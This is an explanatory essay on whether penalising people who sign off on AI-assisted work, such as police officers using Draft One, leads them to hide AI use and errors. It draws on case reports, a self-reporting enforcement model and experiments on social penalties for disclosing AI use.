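# Does punishing users for AI errors lead them to hide AI use and incidents?

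## The question and the people it concerns

AI systems now draft police reports, court filings, clinical notes and computer code. In most of these settings a person, here called the signing user, reads the draft, puts their name to it and answers for any errors, because somebody has to be responsible. Penalties for those errors may make signing users check the AI's work more carefully or use AI less. They may also lead signing users to hide that they used AI, or to say nothing when they discover that it went wrong. The people who could fix the fault, or count how often it happens, then never hear of it.

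Police reports illustrate the problem. In September 2024 Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, wrote to local police chiefs about tools such as Axon's Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft narrative for the officer to edit. His office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. In the memo, which GeekWire obtained through a records request, Clark described what could follow from such a mistake. An officer who missed the mistake would certify the report under penalty of perjury and then testify that it was accurate. If the officer later blamed the AI, nothing could confirm the excuse, because Draft One keeps no copy of its drafts. Officers would have no way to show, in Clark's words, that "theirs was an error of oversight, and not falsehood".

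That distinction matters a great deal to a police officer. American prosecutors must tell defendants about evidence that could discredit a witness, and many keep "Brady lists" of officers whose honesty is in doubt. The Washington State Attorney General's Office concluded in *AGO 2025 No. 2* (2025) that a name does not come off such a list merely because time has passed. A single mention of a colleague who wasn't there could therefore damage an officer's credibility in later trials. Clark was describing what could happen, and he does not mention any punishment of the officer in his example. His office responded by refusing every narrative written with AI help.

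### Why the signer gets the blame

The simplest reason is that rules attach responsibility to a signature. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, a report that an officer produces with AI must name the program, and the officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Signature rules are much older than AI. In *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, airline pilot and researcher James Norman describes aircraft maintenance as a trade of "many hands, one signature". More than 30 technicians may work on an aircraft during heavy maintenance, and one person certifies that it is fit to fly.

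Professional duty also places responsibility on the user. Society gives police officers, nurses and lawyers unusual powers or privileges and expects them to use their own judgement in return. Courts have sanctioned lawyers on this ground for citing cases that an AI invented. "Human in the loop" policies add to the user's responsibility by requiring a person to approve what the system produces. Axon tells police departments that officers are responsible for the final decisions. Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls this a trap because the company sells speed but leaves the officer to do the slow work of checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift of responsibility in a hospital, where a chatbot recommends medicines that the patient should not take and the nurse gets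 the blame for failing to catch the error.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who absorbs the blame for failures of a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Kroll and colleagues apply the term to the case of the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

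The term fits the police officer less neatly. A safety driver has seconds to react, after long stretches of doing nothing. An officer was at the scene, and can rewrite the draft or throw it away. What the officer may lack is a realistic chance of catching everything. Clark thought some errors so small that reviewers would miss them, and Stanley expects many officers not to review the drafts at all, because the output is wrong just rarely enough to lull them. Neither gives a figure for how many errors get past review. A good deal hangs on that number, since an officer who signs an easily spotted falsehood looks much more like a careless checker than a crumple zone. (Whether onlookers blame the human in a human-AI team more than they should is a separate matter, which experimenters have tested.)

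### Three penalties and two things to hide

Arguments about "punishing AI users" tend to run together three different costs:

- a **penalty for use** falls on someone because they used AI, whether or not the work was wrong, and it may be formal or social;
- a **penalty for error** falls on someone because AI-assisted work contained a mistake;
- a **penalty for concealment** is an extra cost for hiding or denying the AI use or the error.

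A recent Arizona case is a nearly pure example of a penalty for using AI rather than for making an error with it. In October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man he accused of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour, and noted at the end of his report that an AI tool, Truleo, had assisted with it. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), nobody had pointed to an error, but the court official Daniel Fenzel released the man because he could not tell whether an AI had written the allegations and so could not determine probable cause. The order allowed the case to return, though Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, adds that the man then missed his next court date. The coverage reports consequences for the prosecution but none for the trooper. Still, a colleague reading the news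 could easily conclude that the trooper was wrong to mention the software.

The county's prosecutors responded by emailing police agencies a template for reporting AI use. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported on the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (Focal News, 2026) describes the template. It states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", that all the facts came from the officer, and that the officer keeps full responsibility. A standard form may well make disclosure (telling the people who receive the work that AI helped with it) safer, but it would also make disclosure less informative if officers pasted it in regardless of what the AI had done. Disclosure does not always cause a case to fail. When a second officer disclosed a Draft One narrative in November, Fenzel gave it limited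 weight but still found probable cause on the lesser charges. He rejected the felony charge because the narrative lacked evidence for one element of that charge.

The consequences of using AI can be much milder than a lost case. In August 2024, someone in Seattle complained that a police sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The complaint, as reported, was about the tools and not about a mistake in the reports. The sergeant went through an investigation, and the watchdog's review ended by advising the department to write an AI policy and make officers disclose their AI use, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*.

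Users who sign off on work can avoid each kind of penalty in a different way, so it helps to consider the penalties separately. They can avoid a penalty for using AI only by giving up the tool or hiding its use, because careful checking offers no protection. Checking does help them avoid a penalty for errors, but so does hiding a mistake discovered after signing. A penalty for concealment encourages users to be open if they think they would otherwise be caught.

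Hiding AI use is also separate from hiding an error. An officer might disclose at the end of the report that Draft One was used, then notice the phantom colleague a week later and tell nobody. Another might correct the report at once but hide the AI's role by calling the mistake a typing error. Anyone trying to count AI failures will miss both cases.

Writers often apply evidence from one of these cases to another. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, discuss both the contempt that workers fear for using AI and the blame that users bear for its false output under the heading of "shaming". Both may be unfair, but evidence that workers hide chatbot use from scornful colleagues does little to show whether fining lawyers for bad citations would stop them from reporting such errors.

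### The claim as a chain

The claim that punishment hides AI failures is really four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The penalty raises the cost of candour.
2. Signing users respond by hiding their AI use, their errors, or both.
3. Organisations then record AI failures as human mistakes, or do not record them.
4. Estimates of the failure rate, meaning AI failures divided by AI uses, come out wrong.

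Any step between punishing users and losing information about AI errors can fail. A penalty that is the same whether the user confesses or gets caught does not discourage confession. Users may respond to a penalty by checking harder or by dropping the tool. Good records may reveal the AI's part whatever the user says. The California law requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a log of who used the AI, which would address much of Clark's complaint. Researchers who measure failures by testing the system directly do not need users to confess.

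The question covers both incidents and near misses. An *incident* occurs when an AI system's output or action causes harm. West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare intelligence that cited a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. The false material contributed to a ban on Maccabi fans at a game in Birmingham. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) classes this as harm to a community. A *near miss* is an AI failure that could have caused harm but did not, often because someone caught it. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) describes a case in Heber City, where Draft One picked up the sound of a Disney film and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Reporting near misses depends especially on candour, because the person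 who catches one is often the only person who knows about it.

The football case also shows the third link. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Until he corrected himself in January 2026, Parliament had the AI failure on record as a human mistake. The case does not establish the first two links. The force had not authorised the use of AI at the time, as an MP told the Commons in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026), so whoever typed the query had a reason not to mention it, but whether they kept quiet for that reason is a guess. Guildford said that he had believed the Google story and had not meant to mislead anyone, as The Spectator Australia reported. He later stepped down after criticism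 of both the unchecked intelligence and the wrong answers to MPs, so the case does not show whether the penalty was for the error or for the false denial.

Records can be wrong even when nobody hides anything. Stanley retells how more than 400 American B-17 bombers were lost in nearly identical crash landings during the Second World War. Investigators found no malfunction and blamed the pilots. Then a psychologist noticed that the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps sat close together and looked the same, and that exhausted pilots were pulling the wrong one. Giving the levers differently shaped handles almost ended the problem. The investigators had stopped looking for causes once they could blame the pilots, who had hidden nothing. An AI failure recorded as "officer error" may be misattributed in the same way.

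Something similar holds for the fourth link. A failure rate needs a count of failures and a count of uses, and American policing has had trouble with both. Clark complained that Draft One tracked neither its own errors nor the number that officers fixed. An investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found no record showing whether a given error came from the officer or the AI. As for uses, Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) said there was no way to know how many departments had these tools. These gaps come from product design and a lack of reporting duties, not from officers' fear of punishment, so they would remain even if every penalty were removed.

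### The signer's duty and the lost information

The case for holding the signer responsible is strong in policing. Unlike the software, the officer saw what happened. A false line in a report can put an innocent person in jail, and a busy officer who faces no consequences for mistakes has little reason to spend time checking. Even critics of the technology agree with much of this. Stanley urges officers to check every draft and accepts that users who fail to do so deserve blame in some situations. Maitra and colleagues think that courts have rightly penalised lawyers over false AI citations.

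Opponents of punishment argue that it destroys the information needed to prevent the next failure. They point to cases like the B-17, where blaming people was easy but fixed nothing. EUROCONTROL's Just Culture Manifesto, a statement of principles for safety-critical industries, holds that unfair blame reduces trust and reporting and does not stop human error. This is the conviction of people with long experience, but it still needs evidence. Federico Franchina, writing in the same magazine, adds a problem specific to AI. An air traffic controller might be held liable for following a wrong suggestion from an AI system, and also for ignoring a right one, so the threat of blame gives the controller little guidance about what to do.

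These views are partly compatible, because the same penalty could make an officer read the draft more carefully before signing and say less about it afterwards. The two camps disagree about the size of each effect, and about whether some arrangement can keep the careful reading without discouraging disclosure.

Safety-critical industries have tried two alternatives to punishing people for every error. A *just culture* is a policy that protects people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and wilful breaches. EUROCONTROL's definition protects people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but not for gross negligence. *Blame-free reporting* is a scheme that protects people from punishment for what they report, usually with exceptions. Protection therefore depends on how the person behaved under a just culture, and on whether they filed a report under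 blame-free reporting. If an officer reviews a draft properly and still misses the phantom colleague, a just culture protects the officer even if a defence lawyer finds the error first, whereas blame-free reporting does so only if the officer has filed a report. If the officer signed without reading, a just culture may well punish them, while a reporting scheme might protect them if they admit it, depending on its exceptions.

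Either promise would be especially hard to keep when made to police officers. A police chief can decline to discipline an officer, but prosecutors must tell defendants about problems with a witness's credibility, and the Washington opinion advises them to disclose when they are unsure. An officer's report of an AI error in a sworn statement may therefore be given to the defence lawyer.

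## What theory predicts: when penalties produce care and when they produce silence

An officer who notices the phantom colleague a week after signing can report the mistake or keep quiet. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple model of this kind of choice, and it extends to the officer's earlier decision about whether to check the draft.

### Reporting an error the user knows about

Call the cost of reporting the error *s*. It includes any fine, and also lost standing with colleagues and courts. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless somebody else finds the mistake, and the chance of that is the *detection probability*, *p*. If it happens, the officer pays a penalty for the error, *F*, and perhaps an extra penalty for having concealed it, *C*. Silence therefore costs *p*(*F* + *C*) on average, and an officer who cares about nothing else will report when

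*s* ≤ *p*(*F* + *C*).

Suppose the department imposes the same penalty however the error comes to light (*s* = *F*) and adds nothing for concealment (*C* = 0). The condition becomes *F* ≤ *pF*, which holds only if detection is certain. Otherwise the officer keeps quiet, whatever the size of the fine, because raising it adds the full increase to the penalty for confessing but only a fraction of it to the expected penalty for silence.

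If an officer faces a $5,000 fine for an error and a 0.2 chance of being caught, confessing costs $5,000 and silence costs $1,000 on average. If the department raises the fine to $50,000, silence costs $10,000 on average, and hiding the error saves the officer $40,000 instead of $4,000. To get a report, the department has to change something other than the fine. With the original $5,000 fine, it could charge officers who come forward $1,000 or less, a *self-reporting discount* (a lower penalty for those who report their own error before anyone finds it) of at least 80%. Or it could keep charging them $5,000 and add a $20,000 penalty for concealment, since a 0.2 chance of losing $25,000 also costs $5,000 on average. Better detection helps too, but without a discount or a penalty for concealment, it would have to be perfect.

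The same condition applies when a user decides whether to disclose using AI at all. Here *s* is what the user loses by mentioning the tool, and *p* is the chance that readers work it out anyway. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists influences from earlier research, several of which match terms in the model: how easily readers can detect the AI's contribution, the penalty for misclaiming it, and the harm writers expect from disclosure. Fang and Lee offer the list as a basis for future experiments and do not measure how the influences combine. They note that strict penalties may fail if writers think nobody can tell, which is consistent with the model, where a penalty for concealment has no effect when *p* is zero.

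### Checking before signing

Suppose that, before signing, the officer can check the draft, which takes $40 worth of time and lowers the chance of an error by five percentage points. The check is worth doing if an error would cost the officer at least $800, because 5% of $800 is $40. Assume for now that the officer will eventually notice any error that slips through, and will then either report it or stay silent, whichever costs less.

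With a $5,000 fine and no discount, silence costs the officer $1,000, which is less than reporting costs. Checking therefore saves $50 on average, enough that the officer checks. With a $3,000 fine, silence would cost only $600 and checking would save $30, too little to stop the officer from signing without reading. The larger fine therefore makes the officer more careful, even though it produces no reports. The table compares five rules, assuming that an officer who is indifferent between reporting and silence will report.

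| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Reports? | Saving from a check | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 fine, no discount | $5,000 | $1,000 | No | $50 | Yes |
| $50,000 fine, no discount | $50,000 | $10,000 | No | $500 | Yes |
| $5,000 fine, cut to $1,000 for those who report | $1,000 | $1,000 | Yes | $50 | Yes |
| $5,000 fine, plus $20,000 for concealment | $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes | $250 | Yes |
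| $5,000 fine, full immunity for those who report | $0 | $1,000 | Yes | $0 | No |

Under full immunity, the officer reports errors but has no reason to check, since they can sign anything and confess later without charge. With a charge of $1,000, the officer still reports errors and is exactly as careful as before. In this example, any charge between $800 and $1,000 would lead the officer both to check and to report. The range is narrow because the check is expensive for what it achieves; if it cost $10, any charge from $200 to $1,000 would work.

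### Where the discount comes from

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that letting offenders confess for a reduced fine can save an authority investigations without increasing offences. They built on Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which an authority that cannot afford to investigate everybody investigates people at random and fines the offenders it finds. People commit a harmful act if they gain more from it than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Kaplow and Shavell let offenders confess and pay exactly that expected fine, so the same people offend as before, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess. If 100 people in 1,000 offend and the authority investigates one person in five, confessions reduce the number of investigations from 200 to 180. The authority still has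 to investigate some of the people who don't confess, because otherwise offenders could avoid the fine by staying silent.

The economist Arun Malik independently analysed self-reporting in a 1993 article on regulating pollution that occurs partly by chance. He concluded that self-reports save money by letting the regulator target its monitoring, according to *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*.

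Signing a draft unread doesn't always do harm, since the draft may be fine. Kaplow and Shavell show that the result also holds when harm is a matter of chance, using the example of a firm that takes precautions against a chemical discharge and reports a discharge if one happens. Checking a draft is the same kind of precaution.

Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes that people know what they have done, know the penalties and the odds of detection, and weigh nothing else. Kaplow and Shavell relax some of their other assumptions. If people dislike risk, confession becomes more attractive because it replaces a gamble with a fixed payment. If investigators sometimes blame the innocent or clear the guilty, deterrence gets harder under any rule, but the advantage of self-reporting grows. The cost of processing reports is more of a problem. At a detection probability of 0.2, each confession saves a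 fifth of the cost of an examination on average and adds four-fifths of the cost of collecting a payment. Self-reporting therefore saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as a collection.

That calculation leaves out most of what makes a report of an AI error useful. Kaplow and Shavell mention only briefly that an early report can limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. The same AI fault may be appearing in other officers' drafts, so one report could prevent many errors. This is a reason to set the charge somewhat below *pF*, as long as users still have enough reason to check.

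### A discount or full immunity?

The right discount is hard to set because the chance of detection varies. Suppose defence lawyers comb through the reports of half the officers and find 30% of the errors, while only 10% of the errors in the other officers' routine reports come out. Silence then costs the closely watched officers $1,500 on average and the others $500. If everyone who reports an error pays $1,000, the watched officers check their drafts and report their errors, but the others do neither. If the department cut the charge to $500 to get the others to report, the watched officers would stop checking, because a check would save them only $25.

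It would be better to charge the watched officers $1,500 and the others $500. Kaplow and Shavell similarly recommend giving criminal suspects a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have a lot. An officer who reports the phantom colleague unprompted would get more credit than one who reports it after the defence has asked for the bodycam video. Courts give an informal discount of this kind when they go easier on lawyers who promptly admit their errors.

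*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced fines for firms that disclosed their own violations. The policy cancelled the part of the fine that reflected the violation's seriousness if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within ten days, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a recurrence. If the firm found the violation some other way, the policy cut that part by 75%. It excluded repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm. In the model, a 75% discount on the whole fine would be enough to induce disclosure only if the chance of detection were at least 25%.

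Immunity is most attractive where errors are rarely detected. If the detection probability is 1%, an officer who hides an error pays $50 of a $5,000 fine on average, and checking saves only $2.50 in expected fines. The officer wasn't going to check anyway, so promising immunity hardly reduces care. This may be part of the case for protecting pilots who report mistakes that nobody else saw. Immunity reduces care much more where errors are usually detected.

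A reduced penalty gives officers no reason to report near misses, because an officer who catches the error before signing owes no penalty. Reporting just takes time, and if the department disapproves of AI, reporting also reveals that the officer used it. To get these reports, the department would have to make them quick to file, and either reward them or at least promise not to hold the AI use against anyone.

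### Employers who could log AI use

Employers control much of the evidence about AI errors. A police department, hospital or law firm could record who used AI, keep the AI drafts and compare them with the versions staff signed. Staff who knew about the records would be less likely to sign without reading. But the same records could help an opposing lawyer or a prosecutor prove a case against the employer.

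Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that liability can discourage a firm from monitoring its own staff. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate the argument with a firm that pays a fixed fine for every employee offence the authorities detect. If the firm does not monitor, five employees offend and the authorities detect one offence in five, so it expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is better off not monitoring, and a bigger fine would make monitoring even less worthwhile.

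The result depends on how well monitoring works. In another version of the example, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the detection probability to one in three. The firm then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine, and it will monitor if the reduction in expected fines covers the cost of monitoring. Liability thus discourages logs that expose more errors than they prevent. A log that supervisors seldom read could easily do this, because it would deter few people but lawyers could still request it.

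Arlen and Kraakman write mainly about deliberate misconduct, but they think their conclusions also apply to accidents for which the firm is liable regardless of fault. They give the example of a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls, which is close to AI logging. The recordings discourage fraud but also give investigators proof of any that still happens. Hamdani and Klement raise the same concern about professional firms, arguing that harsh penalties might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. By the same reasoning, an agency might prefer software that keeps no drafts, such as Draft One at the time of Clark's memo, though the incentive doesn't prove that anyone chose the software for that reason.

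The usual remedy is to make the employer's penalty depend on its monitoring. If a firm that monitors properly escapes the fine, it can keep records without risking one. But it would then have too little reason to limit risky activities. A police department that owed nothing as long as it kept good logs might use AI for reports that officers should write themselves. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed rule, under which firms always pay for the harm and pay considerably more if they failed to monitor or report. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest lowering the fine when an authority discovers the violation through the firm's own documents. An employer would then pay less for an AI error that came to light through its own log. California's police law simply makes the records compulsory.

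A small reduction in penalties might not be enough. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that American sentencing rules give companies too little incentive to monitor and report, especially large companies whose managers were involved in the crime. She notes that crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the rules took effect as before. We would expect this if the rules had little effect on detection, but the evidence is indirect, and other factors may have kept the length of the crimes the same.

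### Giving up AI

Users can also avoid penalties by not using AI. Suppose an AI draft saves an officer $100 worth of time, and checking it costs $40. Even after the check, the chance of error is two percentage points higher than if the officer had written by hand. If an error costs the officer $1,000, the added risk costs $20 and the officer gains $40 by using AI. If an error costs $5,000, as it does with the large penalty for concealment, the added risk costs $100 and the officer loses $40 by using AI, so the officer goes back to writing by hand.

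Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much harm errors do to other people. If a false line in a report does $5,000 of damage on average, the officer is right to give up AI. If the damage is $1,000, the department has scared the officer away from a useful tool. Arlen and Kraakman suggest setting the fine at the harm divided by the detection probability, so that the expected fine equals the harm. For $5,000 of harm and a probability of 0.2, that gives a fine of $25,000, which the department would cut to $5,000 for those who report.

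For an officer who knows about an error, a $25,000 fine reduced to $5,000 for reporting it is equivalent to a $5,000 fine with $20,000 added for concealing it. But an officer who honestly missed the error would pay $25,000 under the first rule and $5,000 under the second.

When the penalty is for using AI at all, users cannot avoid it by checking the output. Raising the penalty may lead some users to quit. Those who keep using AI have more reason to hide their use, and they are likely to be the ones who gain most from it or think nobody will notice.

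### What the model leaves out

#### Errors that nobody notices

So far the officer has always found the error eventually, but in reality many errors go unnoticed, and people must choose to look for them. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the Coors brewing company reviewed its Colorado plant and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then used the review to seek more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the problem otherwise. Firms that heard about this had a reason not to investigate themselves.

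A large penalty for concealment could have the same effect on an officer deciding whether to reread old reports. Suppose people who honestly missed an error pay only the ordinary $5,000 fine. An error the officer never finds costs $1,000 on average. Once the officer finds it, reporting it costs $5,000, and so does hiding it, because the $20,000 penalty for concealment now applies, so it would be cheaper not to look. Under the discount, an error costs the officer $1,000 whether or not the officer finds it. This is a good reason to prefer discounts to heavy penalties for concealment when people can choose how hard they look.

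Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for harms that a firm would have fixed if it had investigated. The equivalent for AI would be a higher penalty for errors that a user should catch in an ordinary reading, though someone would have to decide which errors those are.

Officers may also misjudge the risk. If the drafts have been good for months, an officer might think that checking lowers the chance of error by one percentage point when the true figure is five. Checking then seems to save $10 for $40 of effort, so the officer skips it even though the fine is large enough to justify checking.

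#### Conscience

Many people would report a falsehood in a sworn statement because they think it is right to do so. The model can count this motive as an extra cost of silence, but with no discount, doing right would have to be worth $4,000 to the officer to outweigh the saving from hiding. Conscience may also keep people checking under full immunity, so the model probably overstates the harm of immunity. But conscience does not always favour openness, as Fang and Lee suggest that a writer who thinks using AI is unethical may be less likely to admit to it.

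#### Repeated dealings

People who report an error usually have to deal with the same employer or regulator again. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that regulators rewarded American hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed their own violations to the EPA with lighter enforcement afterwards. If that also happened to signing users, they would lose less by reporting than the fine suggests. A police officer may lose more, because reporting can damage their credibility in court for years. If that damage costs the officer at least $3,000, no discount on a $5,000 fine will lead them to report while the chance of detection is below 60%.

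#### Fear of being disbelieved

The model assumes that the department accepts a truthful report, but Clark worried that an officer who blames the AI may have no way to prove it. Suppose the charge for reporting is $1,000, with a 10% chance that investigators decide the officer lied in the original statement and impose $25,000 instead. Reporting then costs $3,400 on average, compared with $1,000 for silence. A saved draft would favour reporting because it would help the officer prove the truth and make a hidden error easier to find. The employer may still prefer not to keep one, for the reasons Arlen gives.

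False reports are also a risk. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may admit to minor violations to distract the regulator from serious ones. Officers could do something similar. If the discount applied only to AI errors, they would also have a reason to blame the software for their own mistakes.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

A fall in the number of reports after a penalty goes up could mean that users are hiding errors or that they are making fewer. A fair test therefore needs a separate count of errors, for instance from an audit of signed work. It also has to allow for the people who report out of conscience. With those conditions, the model yields several predictions:

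- A harsher penalty for error, with no discount for reporting, reduces the number of errors and also reduces the share of known errors that users report.
- A discount close to the expected cost of silence increases reports without much change in the number of errors. Full immunity also increases reports but lets errors rise, mostly in work where somebody would probably have found them.
- Users mainly report errors that were likely to come out anyway. Keeping drafts brings in more reports, especially if users can rely on the drafts to back up their account.
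- A penalty for using AI reduces disclosure, and perhaps use, but does not reduce the number of errors per use.
- Employers that must pay for every AI error keep fewer records of AI use, unless keeping records is compulsory or earns them a large enough reduction in the penalty.

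## Experiments on how people treat AI users, and how users respond

Much of the real penalty for admitting to AI use is social, and no department controls it, whereas in the model a department could set the penalty. Psychologists and economists have measured this social penalty repeatedly since 2024, usually by showing people the same work with and without a note that AI helped. They have done far fewer experiments on how users respond, and most of those concern penalties for using AI rather than for making errors with it.

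### What it costs to say that AI helped

Schilke and Reimann, business-school researchers at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that in these experiments, disclosure reduced trust by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers.

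Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output, and trust still fell. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. These results suggest that a standard disclosure form may not prevent the loss of trust. The Maricopa County template, which calls the AI an "administrative writing aid", uses the kind of wording that failed to prevent it. However, judges who read police reports may react differently from the students, investors and clients in these experiments.

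Trust dropped further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running the work through a detector, than when the user disclosed it. Whether this is a good reason to disclose depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, a user who cared only about trust would do better by staying quiet unless the chance of exposure was above one-half.

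Workers seem to expect a social penalty for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Participants expected others to doubt their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and observers did doubt the people who used it. A conference poster by Reif (2024) describes early versions of three of the experiments. In one, about 500 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard and predicted how others would see them. In another, about 1,200 people rated employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, which can separate a penalty for using AI from a penalty for needing any help. The third, with about 1,750 people, was on hiring. The penalty shrank when the manager also used AI or when AI suited the task, according to eWeek's *AI Adoption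 Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*.

PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that participants who imagined using an AI tool said they would be less likely to disclose it. This comes close to measuring concealment, but the participants were only predicting what they would do.

Patients react much as colleagues do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and they were less willing to book an appointment with them. They were reacting to the doctors' stated use of AI, not to a medical mistake.

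### Paying to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. They first had people in Britain count emojis in five crowded grids, such as frogs among broccoli, and paid them 20 pence for each correct count. Some could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini, which was always right because the researchers had used only grids that Gemini had solved.

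A second group, a representative British sample of 491 people, then judged the workers. Each judge had 40 pence to keep or spend, and every penny spent destroyed five pence of a worker's £1 bonus. The judges saw how often some workers had really pressed the button, but for others saw only what the worker had reported. The table gives the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

| Grids solved with AI (of five) | Judges saw actual use | Judges saw the worker's own report |
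|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges also destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was unrelated to the tool. They destroyed about 26 percentage points more when a worker relied on it completely. Every worker in the comparison had a perfect score, and the job permitted using the button, so the extra penalty was for using AI rather than for making errors or breaking rules.

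Imposing the penalty also cost judges little, about seven pence to destroy 36% of a bonus. The median judge destroyed 20% of the bonus of a worker who used AI throughout, well below the average, so a minority of harsher judges accounted for much of the loss. Counting emojis is also an unusual job because workers contribute almost nothing but effort. A police sergeant may care less about how hard an officer worked on a report than about whether it is true. Still, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) also report in *The AI Penalization Effect* that people reduce the pay of workers who use AI.

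### Suspicion of people who say they used none

Workers who said they had not used the AI lost slightly more (11.5%) than workers whom the judges could see had not used it (9.7%). Niszczota and Grützner think the judges suspected some of the workers who denied using it of lying. Such a denial is hard to believe when the AI is one click away.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The difference is statistically significant in a model that fits a single trend through all six levels of use. But when Niszczota and Grützner compared each group with the workers who had no access to AI, those who reported no use did not lose significantly more. The researchers also point out that every worker in the self-report group had to give a number. Real users can stay silent, which may attract less suspicion than a denial among a series of admissions.

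Even if the suspicion is real, it is far too weak to make lying unprofitable. A worker who used AI on all five grids and said so lost about 32 pence, but would have lost only about 12 pence by claiming to have used none, because the judges saw only the claim. The suspicion cost honest non-users about two pence, while a heavy user could save about 21 pence by lying. If police departments worked the same way, an officer who wrote every report by hand would be slightly distrusted because of colleagues who hid their use of Draft One, and those colleagues would still gain by hiding it.

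### Workplaces where the penalty fades

Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software with AI features, ran an experiment with 961 American office workers in spring 2026. All read the same email summarising a business proposal, supposedly from a colleague. Those who also read a note that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but it does not give the underlying rates, so the absolute difference may be small. When the note said that AI had helped the colleague support the team and the client, 51% recommended the colleague, compared with 43% when it said that AI had saved time. Both rates were lower than when AI was not mentioned.

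The laziness penalty almost vanished among participants who said their workplace celebrated AI. Atlassian concludes that culture is "the real fix", though it has an interest in that conclusion because it wants employers to embrace AI. It may be right, but it did not assign people to workplaces. Participants described their own team's norms, and people who like AI may choose enthusiastic employers or see their employers as more enthusiastic than others would.

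A study of Microsoft's own engineers provides a better test, though Microsoft also sells AI tools. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly assigned whether the engineer read that the author had used AI, and whether the author was described as a beginner or a senior engineer. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same reviewers rated beginners lower for identical code, so the method could detect a bias. Almost 98% of the reviewers used AI to write code themselves.

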